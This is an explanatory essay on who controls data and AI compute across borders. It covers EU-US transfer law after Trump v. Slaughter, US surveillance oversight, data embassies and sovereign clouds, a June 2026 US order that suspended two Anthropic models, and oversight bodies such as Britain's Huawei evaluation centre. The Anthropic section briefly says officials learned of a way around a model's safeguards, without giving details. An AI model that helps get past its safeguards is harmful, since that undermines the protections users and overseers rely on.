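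On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The ruling gave critics a new argument, because EU law requires independent supervision of data protection and the Commission's 2023 decision relies on the FTC's independence. Schrems's organisation, noyb, counted 259 references to the FTC in the decision and called on the Commission to withdraw it (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). The chair of the EU regulators' board, more cautiously, asked the Commission in a letter to assess whether the ruling affected the framework (Talus, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026).

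Critics also think the ruling undermines the review court. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) disagree in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They argue that the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president, but the executive branch itself promised not to dismiss the review court's judges without cause. A regulation binds the executive until the executive repeals it through a proper process. The Supreme Court also left open whether Congress can protect judges outside the ordinary courts from dismissal.

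They are defending a design they helped to propose in 2022, but they seem right about what the Supreme Court decided. Schrems's group also has a point that the president can change the executive order at any moment. The judges have legal protection today, but a future order and regulation could remove it. The Justice Department issued the present regulation on the same day as the executive order, so a repeal might also be quick.

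EU and US officials said at Duball's conference in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework, and the Commission's Louisa Klingvall said it mainly concerned the commercial side. Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) says the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision but the Court of Justice could strike it down. Schrems is preparing a third challenge.

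A loss in court would not necessarily stop transfers. If the court objected only to the FTC's lack of independence, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, which most already use. If it objected to American surveillance, those clauses would be in doubt too. The Munich hospital's transfer to Abu Dhabi would already depend on these clauses, unless the hospital first sent the scans to the company in the United States.

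### Fewer overseers, and a surveillance law that has expired

The framework depends partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which the executive order asks to review the complaint system every year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. The one remaining member is a Republican, and the board needs three members for a quorum (Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026)).

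Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were unlawful (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling in July, then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Slaughter*. The case was still undecided in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. The members have a better argument than the FTC commissioner had, because PCLOB mostly investigates and advises, and *Slaughter* did not overturn an older rule that allows some bodies with only those powers to be independent.

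PCLOB's staff still publish reports. According to their April 2026 report on Section 702, the National Security Agency followed the targeting rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 to 2024. An error rate of 0.18%, applied evenly to the 349,823 targets of 2025, would mean about 630 mistaken targets. No board with a quorum voted on the report, and civil liberties groups dismissed it as the product of a single member. Much of it also concerns searches for Americans' messages, which matter little to people outside the United States.

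Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Collection continues under an approval from March and can last until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). If Congress doesn't renew the law, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect foreigners much better than the present system. But in June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

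Most American critics want a reform that would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. Foreigners would gain nothing from this reform because the requirement would cover only searches for Americans' messages.

In March 2026 a surveillance court judge also identified serious problems with the filtering tools that agencies use to search the data. The public can't assess these problems because the government missed the 13 September deadline for publishing the opinion (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*) and still hadn't published it by early December.

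### The OECD declaration

In December 2022 the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and the EU adopted a declaration on government access to personal data that companies hold. It covers police and intelligence work, including orders for data stored abroad, and has seven principles:

- Access has a basis in law.
- It serves legitimate aims and is not excessive.
- Officials get approval in advance, with stricter approval for more intrusive access.
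- Only authorised people handle the data, and they keep it secure.
- The public can see the rules, and governments report on their use of them.
- Independent bodies oversee the agencies.
- People have a means of redress.

The declaration is not legally binding. A patient can't sue under it, and the OECD can't inspect an intelligence agency or fine a government. It also covers only data held by companies, which excludes much of what agencies intercept themselves. It is mainly useful as a standard for judging governments. For example, a country with no independent oversight of its intelligence services would find it hard to claim that it meets the declaration.

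The United States signed the declaration, but two years later it left its own oversight board without a quorum. This suggests that the declaration, which provided no penalty, does little to constrain a government.

### The American rule on bulk data

A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, protects Americans' data from foreign governments. It restricts transfers to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies with close ties to them. The restrictions cover a company if, for example, owners from those countries hold at least half of it.

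The rule applies above certain volumes in a 12-month period, such as health data on more than 10,000 Americans, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or genomes of more than 100 people. It still applies if the data is encrypted or has names removed. Companies may not sell such data to the listed countries. To hire a supplier or employee with ties to those countries, companies must meet federal security requirements meant to keep that supplier or employee from reading the data.

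The rule doesn't protect the Munich hospital's scans, because the patients aren't American. If a hospital in Ohio sent 50,000 scans to the same building, the rule wouldn't stop the transfer itself, because the Emirates isn't on the list of countries. But the hospital's American cloud company would have to check whether any contractor with access was, for example, a Chinese-owned maintenance firm. An American company that sells bulk data to a buyer in an unlisted foreign country must also make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to a listed one. That promise has the same weakness as the certificates that chip buyers sign. Public evidence of enforcement is still scarce.

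### What covers the new hosts

None of these arrangements was designed for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand, and they offer little protection there.

| Arrangement | Position of the Gulf and South-East Asian hosts |
|---|---|
| CLOUD Act agreements | None of the hosts has one, but American orders can still reach American operators there |
| EU-US Data Privacy Framework | It covers transfers to companies in the United States. The limits on American intelligence protect everyone, but the hosts' residents can't use the complaint route |
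| OECD declaration | None of the hosts signed it. Indonesia and Thailand began membership talks in 2024 |
| US bulk data rule | None of the hosts is a listed country, so Americans' data can go there, with conditions on some sales and suppliers |

The biggest gap is in the limits on host governments. Malaysia's data protection act doesn't apply to the federal or state governments, and Singapore's doesn't apply to public agencies. Criminal procedure laws set some limits on what the police may demand, but foreign customers have no equivalent of the American complaint route, which has itself been little used.

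The published terms of the chip agreements for the Emirates and Qatar cover diversion, site security and customer checks. They do not limit what the host country's authorities may demand from an operator, though governments could have included such limits. A customer who wants them has to negotiate them or rely on a treaty that gives the data immunity.

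## Data embassies and sovereign clouds

A treaty can keep the host country's police out of a server room, but it doesn't stop a software supplier from ending the service that runs there. A customer therefore needs to know who controls each part of a data centre and which governments can give those people orders.

Some arrangements deliberately divide this control. In a data embassy, the host state agrees that another state's law and immunity protect the data in all or part of a data centre. A sovereign cloud is a cloud service set up so that a chosen country's law, staff or encryption keys control the data.

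### Who controls what

| Control | What the holder can do | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the building | Cut the power, admit visitors, end the lease | A treaty or a long lease |
| Employing the administrators | Copy data, change settings, close accounts | Local staff, access logs, confidential computing |
| Holding the encryption keys | Read stored data, or make it unreadable for good | Dividing the keys between two organisations |
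| Updating or stopping the software | Add a hidden function, withhold security fixes, end the service | Testing updates locally, a right to keep running a copy |
| Deciding disputes in court | Order anyone within the court's reach to use the controls above | Treaty immunity, suppliers outside the court's reach |

Encryption keys are the easiest control for customers to take back from a cloud operator. The operator usually encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key. If the customer keeps the master key on its own equipment, the operator must send the customer a request whenever it needs to open a file. The customer can record these requests and refuse any it doesn't recognise.

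After approving a request, the customer needs confidential computing to keep the data hidden from the operator. A customer with its own keys can lock everyone else out of its data, but it can't make a supplier keep providing the software needed to run a service.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia provides most of its public services online, so an invasion or cyberattack that destroyed its data centres could stop the government from working. In June 2017 Estonia signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential data there. e-Estonia (2020), a government service that promotes the country's digital work, lists ten datasets for backup, including court files, the treasury's system, and the land, business and population registers.

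Estonia didn't rely on the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, because it didn't want to be the first country to test in court whether the treaty covered servers, as the Estonian legal adviser Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*.

The agreement, reprinted in the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Projet de loi* (2017), bars Luxembourg from searching or seizing the premises or the data, and gives Estonia's equipment immunity from all legal process. No Luxembourg official, including a judge or police officer, may enter without permission from Estonia's authorised representative. In a fire or similar emergency, Luxembourg may presume that it has permission. Estonia may use any encryption it chooses, which would protect the data from anyone who entered during an emergency.

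Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives it fewer rights over the data centre than Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, suggested when he told Euronews (2019) that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". International and EU law govern the agreement, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps, and the Luxembourg government told its parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy. The immunities don't cover people, so the agreement doesn't protect an Estonian engineer working there from arrest.

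According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, Luxembourg's government owns the building and leases a dedicated space in it to Estonia. Estonia owns the equipment, and its information security authority is responsible for protecting the system.

Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then give the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. If nobody can identify that representative, as might happen during a foreign military occupation of Estonia, Luxembourg must protect the data as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. Three arbitrators would settle any dispute the countries couldn't resolve themselves.

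Little of this has been tested publicly. In 2014, before the agreement, Estonia and Microsoft tried running the president's website and the official gazette from Microsoft's commercial cloud. The trial provided some evidence about moving public services abroad, but none about immunity or the later site in Luxembourg. No court or arbitrator appears to have ruled on the agreement. It is hard to find published results of any exercise in which Estonia ran its main registers from Luxembourg, and the agreement doesn't require such an exercise or an outside audit.

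The promise is still fairly believable because Luxembourg would lose a lot by breaking it. Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg wants to attract other customers as a trusted place for data. But Estonia's arrangement is much simpler than one for an AI data centre would be. A backup can stay encrypted nearly all the time and doesn't need advanced AI chips. A government that wanted to run AI models in a data embassy would have to decrypt its data for processing and keep getting new chips from the exporting state.

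### Saudi Arabia's draft law and the Emirati plans

Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to many countries and companies at once. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*. A hub would be a data centre or a clearly defined part of one. Reed Smith and DGA Group (2025) describe the three kinds of hub in the draft.

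| Hub | Who would run it, and for whom | Whose law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia | That government's |
| Extended | Authorised companies, for themselves or their customers, under a further arrangement | That of the foreign government with the agreement |
| Virtual | A local provider, for foreign customers | That of the customer's home country, if Saudi Arabia has designated it |

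Suppose the Munich hospital from the earlier example stored its scans in a Virtual Hub, and Saudi Arabia had designated Germany. A German court could order the provider to disclose or preserve the scans, and the Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order. But the Saudi authorities could intervene if the activity threatened the kingdom's vital interests, as Bird & Bird's *KSA* points out. A government can interpret "vital interests" broadly, so this exception could remove much of the protection when the hospital most needed it. Private Hubs would be safer because the draft gives them diplomatic privileges and immunities.

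The Saudi law also couldn't bind courts elsewhere, so a provider's American parent company could still face a CLOUD Act order for the scans.

CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* notes that the Council of Ministers would decide later which authority regulates the hubs. Saudi Arabia had not enacted the law by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and there is no public sign that it has since. Customers therefore can't yet rely on any of these protections.

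In February 2025 the United Arab Emirates and France announced that they wanted to set up "virtual data embassies" in both countries as part of an AI partnership. Published terms as detailed as Estonia's are hard to find.

### Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud

Abu Dhabi's government has also bought a sovereign cloud for its own use. In this case the host government owns the data but relies on a foreign company for the software. In March 2025 its Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary. The system is supposed to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government bodies, residents and businesses.

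Core42 runs the service on Microsoft's Azure cloud technology and adds its own control platform, Insight. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the combination "enables government entities to maintain data sovereignty". The announcement doesn't explain how, or specify who holds the keys, whose administrators can reach the data or how long the system could run without Microsoft's updates. It also mentions no audit. The government's contract may address these points well, but residents whose records are in the system can rely only on the company's promise.

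Microsoft owns a stake in G42 and has a seat on its board, so the two companies are not very independent of each other. In 2023 they planned to use data centres belonging to Khazna, a joint venture between G42 and the telecoms company e&, according to Data Center Dynamics. If G42 becomes an American company, as it reportedly intends, both companies behind Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud will be subject to American law. Abu Dhabi would still have police, courts and physical access to the machines, so it could stop anyone from removing them, but it would have more trouble stopping an American court from ordering either company to copy data over the network.

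### S3NS in France

The French company S3NS divides control more clearly. Thales, a French defence company, controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology in three French data centres. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gave S3NS's main service, PREMI3NS, a demanding security qualification called SecNumCloud. SecNumCloud limits a single non-European shareholder to 24% of the operator and all such shareholders together to 39%. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, the rules also require strict separation between systems, and S3NS operates its Google Cloud region autonomously.

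ANSSI's approval is better evidence than anything Abu Dhabi has published, because the French government agency checked S3NS's service against hundreds of requirements before qualifying it. Thales goes further and advertises protection against foreign laws that apply outside their own borders. Abilian, a French software company that scored the service for sovereignty, says S3NS has legal structures that shield customers from foreign law, but notes that nobody has certified the immunity as absolute.

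Abilian also found that S3NS could keep running on a licensed copy of Google's software if Google stopped supplying it, but only for a time, because the copy would gradually become less safe without Google's security fixes. Customers could use that time to move elsewhere. That may be enough for a company with ordinary office software, but moving is harder for one that has built its products on Google's tools.

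S3NS also sells CRYPT3NS, which adds encryption controls to ordinary Google data centres, as Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty* explains. The keys are outside Google's systems, and a central log records every request to decrypt data, according to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*, an unofficial catalogue. But S3NS and Thales run the key system, so customers who use it have to trust Thales with their keys rather than hold them themselves.

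Thales is building a German version with the same technology, so that each country's site can take over if the other fails. Aviation & Defence Universe reports that the German version was due to leave its preview stage by the end of 2026.

| | Estonia in Luxembourg | Abu Dhabi's cloud | PREMI3NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or contract | Treaty immunity and 24 months' notice | Multi-year agreement, terms unpublished | French and EU law, and a licence for a copy of Google's software |
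| Company structure | Luxembourg owns the building, Estonia the equipment | Core42 belongs to G42, which Microsoft partly owns | Thales controls the operator, with limits on non-European owners |
| Technology | Any encryption Estonia chooses | Insight, design unpublished | Systems separate from Google's |
| Outside check | None published | None published | ANSSI qualification |

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

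Thales took these steps because storing data in Europe doesn't put it beyond the reach of American law. At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France declined to guarantee that it does. Heise's *Not sovereign* reports that senators had asked about data the company receives through UGAP, the purchasing body that serves schools, town halls and other public offices. "If we are compelled, we provide the data," one of the Microsoft representatives said, according to ActuIA.

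Carniaux's answer matters because Microsoft can keep a promise to store data in France and still obey an American order to copy it. A guarantee about where data is stored therefore does not, by itself, keep it from a foreign government.

The answer doesn't apply in the same way to PREMI3NS. Google doesn't run the service and, if the separation works, can't retrieve customers' files, but it still writes the software. An American order to hide a function in an update would be unusual, but if one were given, S3NS would have to notice the function before installing the update.

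The Senate inquiry concluded that the French state had failed to protect public data adequately from the digital giants. France has since moved some of that data. A witness told the French National Assembly that the Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical data that had used Microsoft's cloud, chose the French provider Scaleway in 2026. The change removes Microsoft as the cloud operator, but French providers still buy most of their AI chips from another American company.

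### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

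Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Officials disagreed about how serious the problem was. One told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort.

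American institutions got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 of them, while foreign governments and companies still had no date for regaining access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In the letter lifting the controls, the department reserved the right to reimpose them (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

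Users abroad therefore lost Fable for nineteen days without warning. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* includes remarks by Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who said that British researchers had been studying the technology, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. His remarks describe a real interruption but give no evidence that patients were harmed. The hospitals were running trials of a very new model, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. The interruption would have been much worse for a hospital that had relied on Fable for a year.

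Politicians elsewhere drew the same lesson. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed a package of laws to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud and AI, and the order added to the case for them.

The legal basis for the order was shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. But Fable's users receive only the model's answers, never its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the technology. The order is also hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2009 opinion that cloud computing is a service, or with the November 2026 rule, which controls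 remote access by licensing the chips. A company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

Foreign users can't easily predict the next interruption either. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the government now effectively licenses the most powerful models, under a framework it calls voluntary and has declined to publish. In June, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

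### Continuity as something owed to the host

The June order had no effect on chips already installed abroad, so a data centre in Johor or Abu Dhabi could keep running them. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could also keep using it. Cloud software usually works for a while after its supplier stops sending updates, but a model that runs only on its developer's servers can become unavailable the same day.

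To prepare for the loss of an AI model, a host government can require hospitals and tax offices to test a second one, keep an open-weight model ready on local chips, and negotiate the right to use a copy of essential software. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Bracy that companies should include such a loss in their continuity plans. These precautions cost money, and the spare model will often be worse than the one it replaces.

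In April 2025 Microsoft pledged to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. But customers may have no service while a lawsuit is under way. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case also shows that EU rules, as well as American ones, can interrupt a service in another country.

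The exporting state could offer more than a company can, because it issues the orders. It could promise a host written reasons and a fixed period of notice before it interrupts an essential service. Estonia gets 24 months' notice from Luxembourg. Even BIS's November rule gives data centres with existing Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. Anthropic's customers in allied countries got no notice. The published terms of the Qatar agreement commit the United States to authorising chips through 2028 but make no such promise about the services that run on them.

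Giving notice would be a mistake in a true emergency, because it would also give attackers time to use a dangerous model. But an emergency order can make exceptions. Commerce showed on 26 June that it could exempt named institutions from the controls on Mythos. It could have put hospitals and cybersecurity agencies in allied countries on the same list.

### Where full control conflicts with monitoring

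The United States has reasons to want the power over data centres that host countries fear. IFP, a Washington think tank, advised the Commerce Department to favour American-operated clouds over chip sales in countries that aren't close allies. An American operator can check customers, record basic patterns of use and cut off access, whereas a chip seller loses "both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". To satisfy partners worried about sovereignty, IFP suggests building the data centres in their countries and using confidential computing.

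That compromise protects secrecy fairly well. To enforce its chip rules, the exporting state mainly needs to know where the chips are, who the customers are and how much computing they use, not the customers' keys or files. The host or customer could therefore hold the keys while the operator reports the information the state needs. The compromise does little for continuity, because the American operator could still shut the service down.

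A data embassy can also make it harder for the exporting state to enforce its chip controls. Suppose a foreign government filled a Saudi Private Hub with 10,000 advanced AI chips. BIS needs the host's cooperation to inspect chips abroad, but if the hub had immunity like Estonia's, Saudi officers couldn't enter without the foreign government's permission. A Saudi court might also be unable to seize chips that the owner had obtained illegally. Under the draft law, any country that signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia, possibly including China, could have a hub.

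The United States could deal with this by making the foreign government's consent to inspections a condition of the export licence. The hub agreement could also protect the data without giving the chips immunity. Inspectors could then read serial numbers and check that no chips were missing, but could not open files or copy disks. Estonia's agreement protects the equipment as well as the data, so it would need changes before anyone used it as a model for an AI data centre.

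Agreeing on who can stop the machines is much harder. A host with full control can ignore an American demand to cut off a prohibited customer, but without that control, a hospital in the host country can lose its AI service because of a dispute in Washington. One option is to have a local operator cut off individual customers when both governments agree, and to give no foreign company the ability to shut down the whole site. Both governments would have to accept that the host might sometimes refuse an American request, and that it could lose the next shipment of chips as a result.

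## Independent overseers and what they publish

The US Commerce Department made the chip agreement with Qatar and will judge whether Qatar keeps to the security terms, but it has not published those terms in detail. Nvidia inspects its own customers. A bad result would embarrass either of them, and neither has to make it public. An outside overseer could report more freely if the people it inspects can't control it.

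### What makes an overseer independent

An operator that picks its own inspector can pick a lenient one, so someone else should appoint the inspector and have the sole power to dismiss them. Who pays for the inspector matters less than who sets the budget. ZTE had to pay for its compliance team, for example, but gained little influence over it because BIS chose the members. An inspector who has to ask the operator for funding each year is in a much weaker position.

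An overseer needs to see every room and every relevant record at short notice, and to compare the operator's records with records kept by others. It also needs the right to publish without permission from the people it criticises, although they can reasonably ask for a few weeks beforehand to correct errors and point out secrets.

Even an overseer with all of this can only describe problems, so someone else must have a duty to respond by a deadline, either by fixing the problem or by explaining publicly why they won't.

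Governments can also take independence away. PCLOB, the American surveillance watchdog, lost its quorum in 2025 when the president removed three of its members.

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain allowed the Chinese company Huawei to supply its phone and broadband networks on the condition that British experts could take the equipment apart. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff read Huawei's source code, tested the company's products and reported weaknesses to Huawei, the network operators and the government.

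The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how the British government kept control of the centre even though Huawei owned it. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of the centre's senior managers. Its cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approved the yearly programme of work. Permanent staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2020, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

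In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board to monitor the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it in its last years, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and telecoms companies such as BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. Each year the Board commissioned Ernst & Young, at the government's expense, to audit whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

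These audits were useful but narrow. The auditors checked budgets, hiring, planning and cooperation from Huawei, but not the quality of the technical work or who could enter the building. For 2020 they found that the controls worked, with four exceptions. In the most telling one, six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre had requested from Huawei arrived late, a problem that earlier audits had also found. The Board decided that the delays had done no harm.

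The Board was more worried about access. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the Board insisted four times in one report that nothing should restrict that choice.

The Board's terms of reference let the National Security Adviser decide who received its reports and barred members from disclosing information without the owner's consent. The government nevertheless published the annual reports. The last two had no confidential annex, so the public could read the Board's full assessment.

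### From reassurance to limited assurance

In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks from Huawei were sufficiently mitigated. Three years later, the centre's work had exposed new problems, and the Board said in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* that it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported no material progress on those problems in 2019 and limited progress in 2020.

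Centre staff evaluated more than three dozen products for the 2019 report, according to Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019). The worst defects were in the way Huawei built its software. Engineers write source code, and a build process turns it into the program that the equipment runs. Converge Digest quotes the Board's finding that Huawei's process had "no end-to-end integrity" and used outdated tools, some of which could produce different programs from the same code. The analysts in Banbury could therefore read a product's source code and still not know whether the equipment installed in Britain ran a program built from it.

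The defects came from poor engineering, and many kinds of attacker could exploit them, the South China Morning Post reported. The NCSC did not think the Chinese state had planted them. One flaw found in 2019 was of "national significance", although Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*.

These findings are unusually believable because Huawei had members on the Board. All the Board's members, including Huawei's, agreed to the 2021 report, which refers to "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering. Companies rarely agree to such criticism of themselves unless the evidence is very good.

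### Finding faults and getting them fixed

Huawei was fairly good at fixing individual faults. In 2020 it dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported. It rewrote some of the code behind a group of critical flaws in its broadband equipment, and the centre then examined the new code. Huawei also supplied eight software builds that the centre could match to the source code, and promised to do the same for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

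Hardware took longer. Huawei used an old operating system, made by another company, that would stop receiving normal support in 2020. In 2018 the Board and the British operators said that relying on it in the long term was unacceptable. The HCSEC Oversight Board counted what had happened to the affected circuit boards by the end of 2020:

| Circuit boards | Share |
|---|---|
| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
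| Updated or replaced in 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life in 2020 | 23% |
| Still to fix in 2021 | 25% |

Huawei and the operators fixed about half of the boards in roughly two years, and nearly a quarter dropped off the list because they were too old to support. The Board considered this remarkable progress for a pandemic year, since engineers had to visit much of the equipment in person.

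Huawei's general standard of engineering hardly changed. The Board had seen nothing to give it confidence that the company's five-year improvement plan would work, according to ITPro's *Huawei poses ‘significantly increased risk’ to UK network operators*. In its last report, the Board found "no overall improvement" during 2020. Specific vulnerabilities in the code can be fixed, but careless habits among thousands of engineers are much harder for reviewers in Banbury to correct.

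Nobody had to act on the Board's reports. The centre could report faults and the Board could advise the National Security Adviser, but neither could stop operators from buying Huawei's equipment or order the company to change. Ministers could have excluded Huawei after the warnings of 2018 and 2019, but in January 2020 they decided to let high-risk suppliers such as Huawei provide up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the new 5G networks.

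They reversed that decision in July, banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordering operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. They did so because the United States had tightened its export rules in May 2020 to restrict Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer vouch for products with substitute parts. The American restrictions also affected the inspectors' centre, which Huawei had to move into a new company because its British business was on the US Entity List.

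The centre's work probably helped the NCSC judge what those substitute parts would mean. But a single foreign rule affected policy more than two years of published warnings did. Parliament later gave ministers a firmer legal basis to act, and in October 2022 the government used it to issue binding directions to 35 telecoms companies.

The government has since closed the Board. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the responsible department replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Oversight inside government may be stronger as a result, but the public no longer gets an annual report on equipment that is still in British networks.

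An overseer of AI data centres would probably have a similar record. It could get an operator to account for 500 missing chips much more easily than to fix sloppy customer checks. The agreement could partly close this gap by attaching a consequence to the overseer's findings. For example, BIS could hold back the next shipment if an operator didn't fix a serious fault within 90 days.

The British design also depended on the overseer working in its own country. GCHQ learned about Huawei's product range and its plans for Britain, which is awkward but tolerable for a foreign supplier that wants the business. A host government would object more strongly if American intelligence officials ran a similar centre at a data centre on its soil. It would more easily accept a board with members from both governments and staff approved by both.

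### TikTok, Oracle and Project Texas

The video app TikTok made the most expensive attempt so far to win a government's trust through oversight. Its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, and American officials feared Beijing could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. In 2022 TikTok began moving its American users' data to servers run by the US company Oracle, in a programme called Project Texas. TikTok later said the programme cost more than $2 billion.

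In August 2022 TikTok sent the US government a detailed draft agreement. A separate subsidiary with government-approved directors would control American users' data. Oracle would inspect the source code, build the app from it and monitor the data going in and out. This would have avoided the problem in Banbury, because users would have received an app built from the code Oracle had inspected. The government could have ordered TikTok to suspend the service after certain violations.

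TikTok put much of this into practice without a signed agreement. It published descriptions of the system and opened centres where visitors could see how parts of it worked. The draft agreement became public in 2024 through TikTok's lawsuit against the law that required ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. Outsiders learned a good deal about what Oracle was supposed to check, but published results of its inspections are hard to find.

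The Justice Department told the courts why the plan wasn't good enough. TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle had estimated would take three years to review, and ByteDance kept changing it. The draft still let some American data go to China for business purposes and left ByteDance's executives with influence over the American service. Officials also doubted that they would notice a breach, so the power to suspend the app would be of little use to them.

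ByteDance's own conduct had made things worse. In December 2022 it admitted that employees had obtained data on American journalists while trying to trace leaks. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2024 that TikTok managers sometimes told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside official channels. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

Under the settlement that followed, TikTok's American business moved into a joint venture in January 2026. ByteDance holds 19.9% of the venture, while the investment firm Silver Lake, the Emirati state-backed investor MGX and Oracle each hold 15%. The venture says it will retrain the recommendation system on American users' data, follow recognised standards including ISO 27001, and have outside experts audit and certify its security.

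Oracle is less independent now than it was under Project Texas. TikTok's chief executive told staff in December 2025 that Oracle would audit compliance with the venture's national security terms. Oracle also stores the data and owns part of the company it audits, so it would lose money on both its storage business and its stake if it reported a serious breach. The full national security terms and any audit results are hard to find publicly.

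The government nevertheless accepted this arrangement after rejecting the earlier one, which suggests it cared more about ownership than inspection. G42's reported plan to become an American company reflects the same reasoning. Outsiders can't tell from a list of shareholders whether anyone is copying data or moving chips, though a new owner may well have better motives.

### What a security certificate covers

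Data centre operators often answer questions about oversight by pointing to a certificate. The best known certifies that an operator meets ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The operator decides which sites and services to include, assesses the risks and chooses measures to control them. It then hires an accredited firm to check that the operator's system for managing security exists and works. The certificate lasts three years, and the firm makes shorter visits during that time. Customers can usually see the certificate but not the auditor's detailed findings.

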